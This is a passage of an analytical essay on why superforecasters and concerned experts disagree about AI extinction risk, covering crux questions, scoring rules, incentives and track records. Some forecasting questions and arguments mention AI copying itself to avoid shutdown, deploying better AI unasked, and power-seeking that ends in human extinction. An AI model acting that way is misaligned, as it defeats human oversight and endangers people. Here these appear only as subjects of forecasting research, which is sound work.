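| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% | 2.1% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI without being asked | 10%, 2% | 30%, 20.7% | 0.21%, 0.1% | 1.6% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.1% | −1.6% |
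| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% | −10.3% |

The best question, about AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, would remove only about 5% of the disagreement. One pair shows why. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, and the gap would widen to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael would go down to 19.4% and Blake would barely move, leaving a gap of 19. Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. The organisers combined these into 22%, and weighting the two gaps accordingly gives 21.7 points, one point less than before. (Their published figure is 1.2 points, apparently because they applied a percentage from a logarithmic measure to the gap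 in percentage points.)

Yael expects to stay equally worried on average, because by Yael's own probabilities the possible rise and fall in the forecast cancel out, as they must for any consistent forecaster. The gap shrinks on average only because Blake thinks the warning sign is less likely than Yael does. Even if Blake's 15% is right, Yael's forecast falls on average only to about 21%.

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%. Several events would raise the sceptics' median about tenfold, but the sceptics thought these events very unlikely. AI has since solved well-known open problems in mathematics, but by these forecasts, that kind of progress should hardly change anyone's view of the risk.

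For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate. The sceptics would go up to 1% if the superforecasters' median reached 5%. Participants probably saw such a change as a sign of new evidence, but doubted that whatever persuaded the other side's authorities would persuade them.

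These forecasts are weak evidence of what people will believe in 2030, because an answer can reverse direction when participants have more time to think. When concerned participants had ten minutes, they said that two AI disasters with a large and growing number of deaths would raise their median to 37%. In another round, which allowed about an hour, they gave 17%, lower than their starting point. Some may have decided that such disasters would frighten governments into acting.

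### The next thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about what AI will be able to do. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robotics would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

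At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI or its misuse, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

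Over the whole period, the concerned group's median was therefore 40% and the sceptics' 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the closer agreement to both the longer period and the wider set of outcomes. The wider set seems to account for most of the narrowing. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics', compared with about 4.6 times for any of the bad outcomes by the same date. Extending the period to 1,000 years then reduced the ratio to about 1.3.

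Both groups saw a substantial chance of serious harm, and that agreement matters for policy. But the sceptics may not expect the same catastrophe at a later date, because much of their 30% may come from misery or mass death that humanity would survive.

### Which explanations held up

The organisers considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found little support for the idea that the two sides had failed to engage with or understand each other. In a final survey, each group could list most of the other's best arguments. The study's summary calls the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" and its conclusion calls it "strong". "Moderate" seems right. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right, was missing from the sceptics' account of that group's case.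 If the reader is correct, the sceptics had learned their opponents' claims about AI but may have missed how those claims fitted together.

The weak cruxes show that disagreement about the next few years explained little of the groups' disagreement about AI risk. However, the organisers may have missed better questions, and they didn't ask what people would think if several of the events happened together. There was more support for longer-term expectations as an explanation. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would surpass humans in every relevant respect, whether it would develop goals that led to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

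In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone to get more resources. Eve, a sceptic, shared an argument that engineers would in practice give a system limited goals, such as making many paperclips quickly and cheaply, so that taking over the world would score worse than running a factory. Such a system might still steal or injure people. Wesley, from the concerned group, replied that theoretical results on power-seeking also cover systems with limited goals, and that in a powerful enough system, the reasoning that leads to theft could also lead to humans losing control. They more or less agreed on Carlsmith's fourth step, that AI could do serious damage by pursuing the wrong objective, but disagreed about the fifth, whether the damage would grow until humanity lost power for good.

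*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, divides the premises of such arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The collaboration had fixed the main definition, and both groups cared about avoiding extinction. Eve and Wesley were mostly arguing about a causal premise, namely what behaviour a given way of training would produce. More facts about today's systems will settle that only if both sides think these resemble the systems they are worried about.

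The organisers' last explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and thought base rates a poor guide to something as new as AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found this pattern in what participants wrote, but didn't test whether participants reasoned the same way about other subjects. One commenter on the summary objected that, without such a test, the concerned group's trust in long arguments could be special pleading for one idea.

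Another commenter suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can cite the past as evidence, while someone who expects a break has to explain why, usually in several steps. This seems plausible, and it would explain the difference without assuming that either group has an unusual temperament. But as the first commenter replied, a position isn't more likely to be true because it is harder to argue for, and most long arguments about the future have turned out wrong. Asking both groups about another unprecedented danger, such as mirror life, would help show whether they disagree about how to reason or only about AI.

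### A specified path: AI and biological weapons

If much of the disagreement is about how AI could lead to catastrophe at all, describing one path in detail might reduce it. The institute has since studied one path, in which people use AI to help make a biological weapon. In a 2025 survey, it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The superforecasters' estimates were reportedly much closer to the experts' than they had been on extinction from AI.

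The adversarial collaboration offers a better comparison, because the same people estimated several paths to the same outcome by the same date.

| Extinction by 2100 through | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI killing everyone intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI killing everyone unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| Humans using AI to kill everyone | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

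The gap is far smaller when humans are responsible. Both sides know from history that some people want to kill on a large scale, so they don't have to agree on whether AI will develop dangerous goals of its own. This fits the idea that people disagree less when the mechanism is familiar, although the remaining gap, a factor of 17, is still larger than the one between experts and superforecasters in the tournament.

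The biological survey had other features that would bring estimates closer together. Its threshold was 100,000 deaths, far below extinction, and it asked about risk per year. Biologists can also draw on past epidemics, laboratory accidents and attempts at bioterrorism. In the tournament, the two groups differed by a factor of only 2.6 on whether an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, even without any detailed story about AI. Nuclear war also has a well-understood path, but while the groups agreed on the chance of a thousand deaths, they differed 20-fold on the chance of extinction by 2030. Specifying how a disaster begins may therefore do little to reduce disagreement about how severe it would become.

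Agreement about one path can leave a larger disagreement about the rest. Suppose superforecasters and AI experts both accepted a 0.1% chance of extinction by 2100 from biological weapons made with AI, while their totals for AI stayed at 0.38% and 3%. Their estimates for all other AI paths would then be 0.28% and 2.9%, and the gap between them would grow from about eightfold to about tenfold. To find out whether detail helps, the organisers would have to ask the same people about every major path, at the same death toll and by the same date, and include an entry for paths that nobody has thought of.

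## What forecasters and experts are rewarded for

People who forecast elections or inflation soon find out how well they did, and a tournament can pay the most accurate of them. Someone who gives a careless answer about extinction by 2100 loses nothing. Participants' jobs, funders and reputations outside the tournaments may also give them reasons to prefer a high or low estimate.

### Paying for accuracy

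Tournament organisers normally use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The best known is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains (0.3²) and 0.49 if it stays dry (0.7²).

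Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but answers p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so honesty is the best policy.

This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody can collect a prize afterwards. In every future where someone is alive to be paid, the score is p², which is lowest when p is zero. A forecaster who thinks the risk is 10% and cares only about the money should therefore answer 0%. A catastrophe that leaves survivors avoids this problem, but forecasters still face a long wait for the prize. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said it was very hard to make people care about winning $10 for a forecast about 2100.

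Even when forecasters are paid promptly, the Brier score barely penalizes errors about rare events. If the true probability is 1% and a forecaster answers 0.1%, the error adds an expected penalty of (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. If each point of Brier score were worth $1,000, this tenfold error would cost about eight cents. Another tenfold error, answering 5% when the true probability is 50%, would cost about $200. Superforecasters earned their status in tournaments with this kind of scoring, so the prizes gave them little reason to practise distinguishing 0.1% from 1%.

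*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the logarithmic score instead, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score penalizes the error at 1% only 1/2,500 as much as the error at 50%, while the logarithmic score penalizes it about 1/60 as much. A forecaster who answers zero for an event that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset. But neither score can be calculated after human extinction, because nobody would be alive to do it.

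In the 2022 tournament, the organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accuracy on the shorter-range questions. For the questions about extinction, they needed a reward that did not depend on the outcome.

### Paying people to predict one another

Their solution was reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set out the basic procedure:

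1. The organisers recruit people with a strong record of accuracy and split them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Team members research the question, discuss it among themselves and each submit a forecast.
3. The organisers find the median forecast of each team.
4. They pay each forecaster according to the squared distance between that person's forecast and the other team's median. The smaller the distance, the larger the prize.

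If the other team's median is 2%, an answer of 3% is one percentage point away and an answer of 6% is four points away, so the second answer's squared distance is 16 times as large. The organisers can pay within days, even if the question is about 2100. The choice of target group is crucial, because, as Karger pointed out in the interview, people who had to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a complex question might do best by saying 50%, whatever they believed themselves.

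The method should reward honest work if forecasters expect the other team to work honestly too. In an example from the 2021 paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three answer zero, none of them would gain by working harder and changing their answer alone.

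Karger and colleagues rule this out by assuming that Anna always does the serious work, that the others know someone like her is taking part, that the prize is large enough to be worth the effort, and that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. Under these assumptions, 500 million is the only stable result.

The assumption that careful people will reach the same answer is doubtful for existential risk. Superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates still differed eightfold after four months of discussion. A superforecaster who came to agree with the experts would have no reason to expect that other superforecasters had too, so they would earn more by predicting the view they had abandoned.

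The 2022 paper gives a formula that shows how strong this pull could be. If a forecaster gives weight α to being right and weight π to winning the prize, the best answer is

α/(α + π) × own estimate + π/(α + π) × expected average of the others

Forecasters who expect others to give the same estimate as their own lose nothing by reporting it honestly. But suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 3% and expects the others to say 0.4%. If the prize matters three times as much to them as the truth, their best answer is about 1%. If only the prize matters, their best answer is 0.4%. A consensus could therefore survive even if many people privately doubted it.

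Private information causes a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure but important article may ignore it because the other team probably hasn't seen it. Large teams help when the article reports facts that anyone would accept. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But a larger team doesn't help with a disputed argument about AI, which the other team may have read and rejected.

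### What the experiments found

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned each participant one of three kinds of reward. Seventeen superforecasters, who were scored on accuracy, served as a benchmark.

Each person gave a central estimate for each quantity and four other values to show the likely range. In the table, zero is the average error of the group with no reward for accuracy, and lower numbers mean smaller errors.

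| Group | Who won the prizes | Median error, central estimate | Median error, all five values | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | Five people picked at random | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | The five closest to the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | The five closest to a superforecaster panel | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | The five closest to the outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

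On central estimates, the reciprocal group, who were trying to match the superforecasters, did as well as the Brier group, who were trying to match reality. Both did better than the group with no reward for accuracy. The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group when all five values counted (p = 0.03), but that measure adds up the squared distance of every value from the outcome, so it favours narrow ranges even when a wide range is justified. Judging by the groups' median answers, the reciprocal group gave wider ranges than the Brier group on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two.

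The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people on ordinary questions, but much weaker evidence that it can do so on questions about extinction. Participants had a link to past data for every question, and no question was about an event with a probability below 1%. They were also predicting a panel that turned out to be more accurate than they were, so matching it closely would have improved their forecasts, but nobody knows whether any panel is accurate about extinction.

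A second study shows that a panel can agree and be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters (22 people in the final sample) predicted US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast without any new policy was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Nearly 379,000 people died in 2020, and almost 317,000 more had died by the end of September 2021. Karger and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper that agreement between teams may come from shared misconceptions.

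In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of about 15%. This difference is tiny compared with the gaps between estimates of existential risk. But the temptation to misreport grows as a forecaster's own view gets further from the expected consensus, and that distance is much larger for AI than it probably was for these policies.

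### Good predictors with low estimates

In the 2022 tournament, participants first gave their own beliefs about long-run risks, without payment for accuracy. They then made separate, paid predictions of what the superforecasters and experts would say. The well-known medians, such as 0.38% and 3% for extinction from AI, come from the unpaid answers. The payments therefore gave superforecasters no direct reason to report a low consensus as their own belief, although thinking about other people's answers may have influenced some of them.

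The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. One explanation is that they were better forecasters. Karger and colleagues (2022) cite research by Atanasov and Himmelstein in which such measures helped identify talented forecasters. If their skill extends to forecasting extinction, the low estimates deserve more weight.

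But the pattern could also come from arithmetic. For example, three participants might know nothing about other people's views and assume everybody thinks as they do. Each would then use their own estimate of extinction from AI to predict both medians, which were actually 0.38% and 3%.

| Own estimate | Total squared error, in percentage points | Average error, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
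| 0.0001% | 9 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 4 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 674 | 1.3 |

Measured in percentage points, the extreme sceptic does about 70 times better than the worried participant, because a guess can be at most three points too low but up to 97 points too high. Measured in orders of magnitude, the sceptic does much worse. If the institute's measure of accuracy resembled the percentage-point one, low estimates would have gone with good predictions even without any difference in skill. People do seem to project their own views onto others, since Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts.

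Conformity, by contrast, should lead to fewer extremely low answers as well as fewer high ones, because people adjust their own beliefs towards the group's. It would also help to analyse superforecasters and experts separately. Superforecasters gave lower estimates anyway and may have found it easier to predict a group they belonged to, which would produce a correlation in the pooled data even if neither group showed one on its own.

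If good predictors of opinion gave low estimates of existential risk because they understood the world better, people who were more accurate on questions that have since resolved should also give low estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Short-run accuracy may be the wrong kind of skill, but the result weakens the case for treating good predictors of opinion as good judges of extinction risk, and for now their low estimates are poor evidence that the risk is low.

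### When a vote share looked like a probability

Predictions of other people's answers are also easy to misreport. In June 2025, the institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. "Rapid progress" has no official measure, so the organisers asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality.

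The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Take two experts:

- One thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that the whole panel will recognise it if it comes and nobody will choose it otherwise. On average, this expert expects 23% of the votes to go to "rapid".
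- The other is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

Two experts can give the same answer even if one puts the chance of rapid progress at 23% and the other at zero, so nobody can work out the experts' own probabilities from the vote shares. After readers pointed this out in November 2025, the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

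The question was about progress, not danger, but a reader could make the same mistake with the tournament's paid predictions. An expert who predicted that superforecasters would put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4% might personally have believed it was 10%.

### Careers, companies and sponsors

Prizes in a study are small compared with what participants can gain or lose elsewhere. Most of these outside incentives could push an estimate up or down.

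| Source of reward | Reasons to give a higher estimate | Reasons to give a lower one |
|---|---|---|
| Careers and grants in risk research | A bigger threat makes a better case for funding | Officials may ignore someone who sounds extreme |
| Jobs at AI companies | Danger makes the technology look powerful, and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals | Fear of regulation, the value of company shares, unease about one's own work |
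| Reputation | Nobody wants to have dismissed a real disaster | Nobody wants to be known for a false alarm |
| Sponsors | A donor may want proof that its cause matters | A company may want reassurance |

Motives alone don't show that anyone's estimate has changed. The tournament provides a partial test of whether careers bias estimates, because specialists who exaggerate their own threat should rate it higher than other experts do. Nuclear specialists did not rate the risk of nuclear catastrophe higher. Their median for nuclear extinction was higher than the median for experts from other fields, but lower than the median for general experts on long-run risk. The gap with other fields could come from professional interest or from knowing more about nuclear winter. There were so few nuclear specialists that the test could easily have missed a modest bias.

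Experts may also exaggerate deliberately. A researcher who believes a risk is 0.3%, but thinks governments ignore anything below 1%, might consider it responsible to report 1%. Karger and colleagues predict that people who see a threat as imminent will be the most willing to overstate it and to deny doing so. They present this as a hypothesis to test.

Karger and colleagues also describe a dispute about whether scoring rules should penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates. Supporters argue that underestimating such a risk is a far worse mistake. Karger and colleagues reply that researchers would lose credibility if they deliberately skewed their forecasts, and that policymakers can account for the higher stakes themselves once they have an honest forecast. That seems right, since a 0.3% chance of 8 billion deaths already amounts to 24 million expected deaths, and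 inflating the probability as well would count the stakes twice.

The available comparisons show little effect from working at an AI company. Researchers in industry and in universities gave the same median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues. In the first three rounds of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute compared the answers of industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy experts to questions about AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20.

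Neither result rules out an effect. Some employees may exaggerate the danger while others play it down, leaving the median unchanged. "Industry" also includes many people outside the leading developers. Twenty of the panel's 76 industry respondents worked at five leading AI companies.

The heads of those companies expected much faster progress than the panel did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, whereas the panel's median expert expected US white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. The gap could reflect chief executives' incentive to impress investors or their access to systems that outsiders can't see. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people for private estimates before they join a company and again after they leave.

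Reputation probably matters most when colleagues hold strong views. About 42% of the experts in the tournament, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a reader who quoted the tournament report in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Many people in that movement treat existential risk as a priority. A very low estimate might hurt someone's reputation among them, while a very high one might look naive to superforecasters. But people also join communities whose views they already share, so the difference in attendance doesn't show that social pressure changed anyone's answer. Organisers could test for social pressure by telling a random half of participants that their names will appear beside their forecasts.

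Sponsors' interests have affected methods more clearly than estimates. The main tournament omitted the question on engineered pathogens because of funders' concerns, and Open Philanthropy's staff helped find the worried participants for the 2023 debate. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the 2021 experiments on reciprocal scoring, along with IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community.

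A foundation that funds work to reduce these risks might welcome high estimates, but it also needs accurate ones to choose between causes. Clancy, who worked at Open Philanthropy, argued that the tournament's experts were probably too pessimistic. Nobody has compared estimates from otherwise identical studies with different sponsors, so the effect of sponsorship has not been measured.

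## Whether past accuracy shows whom to believe

A forecaster's employer or sponsor is at best weak evidence about whether to trust their estimate of extinction risk. A record of accurate forecasts would be better evidence, if skill at predicting the next few years carries over to the rest of the century. The organisers of the 2022 tournament planned to test this by asking the same people about both periods. By mid-2025, 38 of their 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published its analysis of those 38 in September 2025.

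The 38 questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. The institute scored experts on questions in their own field. It reported accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary from person to person. This puts forecasts in dollars and in tonnes on the same scale.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most accurate group in the tournament against the least accurate | 0.18 standard deviations, not statistically significant |
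| Median participant against educated members of the public | 1.82 in the participant's favour |
| Median of the participants' forecasts against individual forecasts | About 1 in the median's favour |
| Individual participants against two simple rules | Individuals beat neither |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations is the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, which is too small to justify preferring superforecasters to experts or the reverse. A typical member of the public would have scored at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament, so both groups had some skill.

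One of the simple rules predicted that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The institute explains that both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. If three years pass without a nuclear attack, a rule that gave an attack no chance will score better than a forecaster who sensibly gave it 2%. The same rule gives extinction a probability of zero, and its good record on the 38 questions is no reason to believe that.

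The median forecast did better than individuals because their errors partly cancelled out. Weak evidence suggested that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend. Nearly everyone made the same error on AI, and taking a median can't remove a shared error.

### Fast software and slow hydrogen

The next table gives the probability that each group assigned to the AI outcomes that actually occurred. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

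| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate on all four outcomes. But all four mostly reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they provide little more evidence than a single outcome, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by between two and four to one. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying their ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1. The experts were also surprised, having given these outcomes only about a one in four chance.

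Participants had recent evidence that forecasters could underestimate AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had superforecasters predict what the best scores on two of these tests would be in June 2022. They expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The tournament began that same month, and its participants still predicted scores that were too low. But an analysis published by Open Philanthropy found no overall bias in forecasts from an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress, though they only narrowly beat chance. Adding a fixed correction to every AI forecast would therefore be risky.

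Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. The superforecasters came closer on both questions, which probably helps to explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall even though the experts did better on AI.

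These errors don't fit a general tendency to expect too much or too little change, perhaps because AI developers can improve software quickly, while hydrogen and carbon capture need new plants, equipment and investment. People who are worried about AI can point out that its abilities grow faster than forecasters expect, and sceptics can answer that an AI would still have to act in a physical world where things take longer than planned.

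### Accurate forecasters and the risk by 2100

The institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate group was not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

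This makes a strong correlation between the scores and the risk estimates unlikely. With 169 participants, chance will usually produce a correlation of no more than about 0.15 in either direction, so one of 0.4 would have stood out. A weaker relationship between risk estimates and actual skill could easily have gone unnoticed, because a score on 38 questions or fewer is a noisy measure of skill, and noise shrinks correlations. If only 25% of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15, because the observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of that share, known as the score's reliability.

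A correlation of 0.3 between forecasters' skill and their estimates would be large enough to matter. The middle 90% of the tournament's estimates for extinction from AI spanned a factor of 390,000, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 orders of magnitude. With that correlation, two forecasters one standard deviation apart in skill would differ in their estimates by a factor of about three on average (10 to the power of 0.3 × 1.7). Two forecasters two standard deviations apart would differ by a factor of about ten on average, more than the gap between superforecasters and AI experts.

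Combining all the subjects could also hide two relationships that cancel out. If people who were accurate about AI tended to give high estimates of AI risk, and people who were accurate about hydrogen tended to give low ones, the correlation between those estimates and overall accuracy could be zero. Correlating risk estimates with accuracy on AI questions alone would test this, but there are so few of these questions that the result would be even noisier.

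Even a perfect measure of short-run forecasting skill might not separate the two sides, because the most worried participants in the study by Karger and colleagues did not make extreme short-run forecasts. If a worried forecaster and a sceptic expect the same thing in 2024, the events of that year can't be evidence for either view.

Track records help show whom to believe on shorter-term questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which tracking accuracy identified people and methods that did much better than the baselines. It proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, so that forecasters who do well can be given more weight. These would better measure skill at forecasting AI, but it describes extending the methods to long-run questions as an open problem.

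### A year of AI forecasts

A survey of forecasts for 2025 offers another test, this time among people who mostly expected AI to advance quickly. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people who responded to a call from the AI Digest, a website and newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

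| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
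| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, but predicted about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help in creating such a threat. Although the forecasters were more worried about AI than most, they underestimated a development that bears directly on risk.

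Those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 80% of the second group still expected such machines by 2040, so the comparison can't show how accurate someone who expects them in 2100 would have been.

Two people can also agree about how AI will score on benchmarks but disagree about what the scores mean. Someone may expect AI to score 90% on a set of software problems next year and still think it will take decades to replace software engineers, whose work is much messier than a test. A high score would give that person no reason to expect AI to replace engineers sooner.

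### Does faster progress mean more danger?

Many people who worry about AI would argue that superforecasters should now raise their estimates of the risk. Superforecasters thought AI was unlikely to progress as fast as it has. If their low estimates of extinction risk depended on slow progress, those estimates now have less support. Their forecasts about AI were also less accurate than the experts', and AI is the risk the two groups disagree about most.

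The usual reply is that an AI's ability to solve mathematics problems and its likelihood of killing everyone are separate questions. A simple calculation shows how separate they are. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 25% chance that AI will surpass humans at nearly everything by 2100, and a 1.5% chance that extinction follows if it does, for a combined chance of 0.38%. If the results of the past few years lead the forecaster to raise the first number to 75%, the combined chance triples to 1.1%.

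Fast AI progress gives other sceptics much less reason to raise their estimates of the risk by 2100. In the 2023 debate, the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. Raising that to 100% would increase their estimate of the risk by only a ninth. Fast progress would mainly bring forward the date when they expect this to happen, so it should affect their forecasts for 2030 and 2050 much more than those for 2100.

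But the speed of AI progress could also change how dangerous a given level of ability is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe if progress to 2030 was slow and if it was rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The median expert's estimate for 2100 was five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.

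If superforecasters accepted that ratio, their 2022 estimate of a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 could rise to as much as 10.7%, close to the AI experts' 12%. The 10.7% is an upper limit because it assumes their original estimate allowed for no chance of rapid progress. The calculation is also of little use for estimating the risk of extinction, which depends on whether anyone would survive such a catastrophe. Superforecasters therefore have good reason to reconsider their estimates after underestimating AI progress, but their error doesn't show the experts' estimates are right.

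### What has changed since 2022

The tournament's participants have not updated their forecasts, so the panel offers the best evidence of how opinion has moved. In spring 2026, panellists answered a question repeated from summer 2025 about how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level for people who answered both times.

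| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

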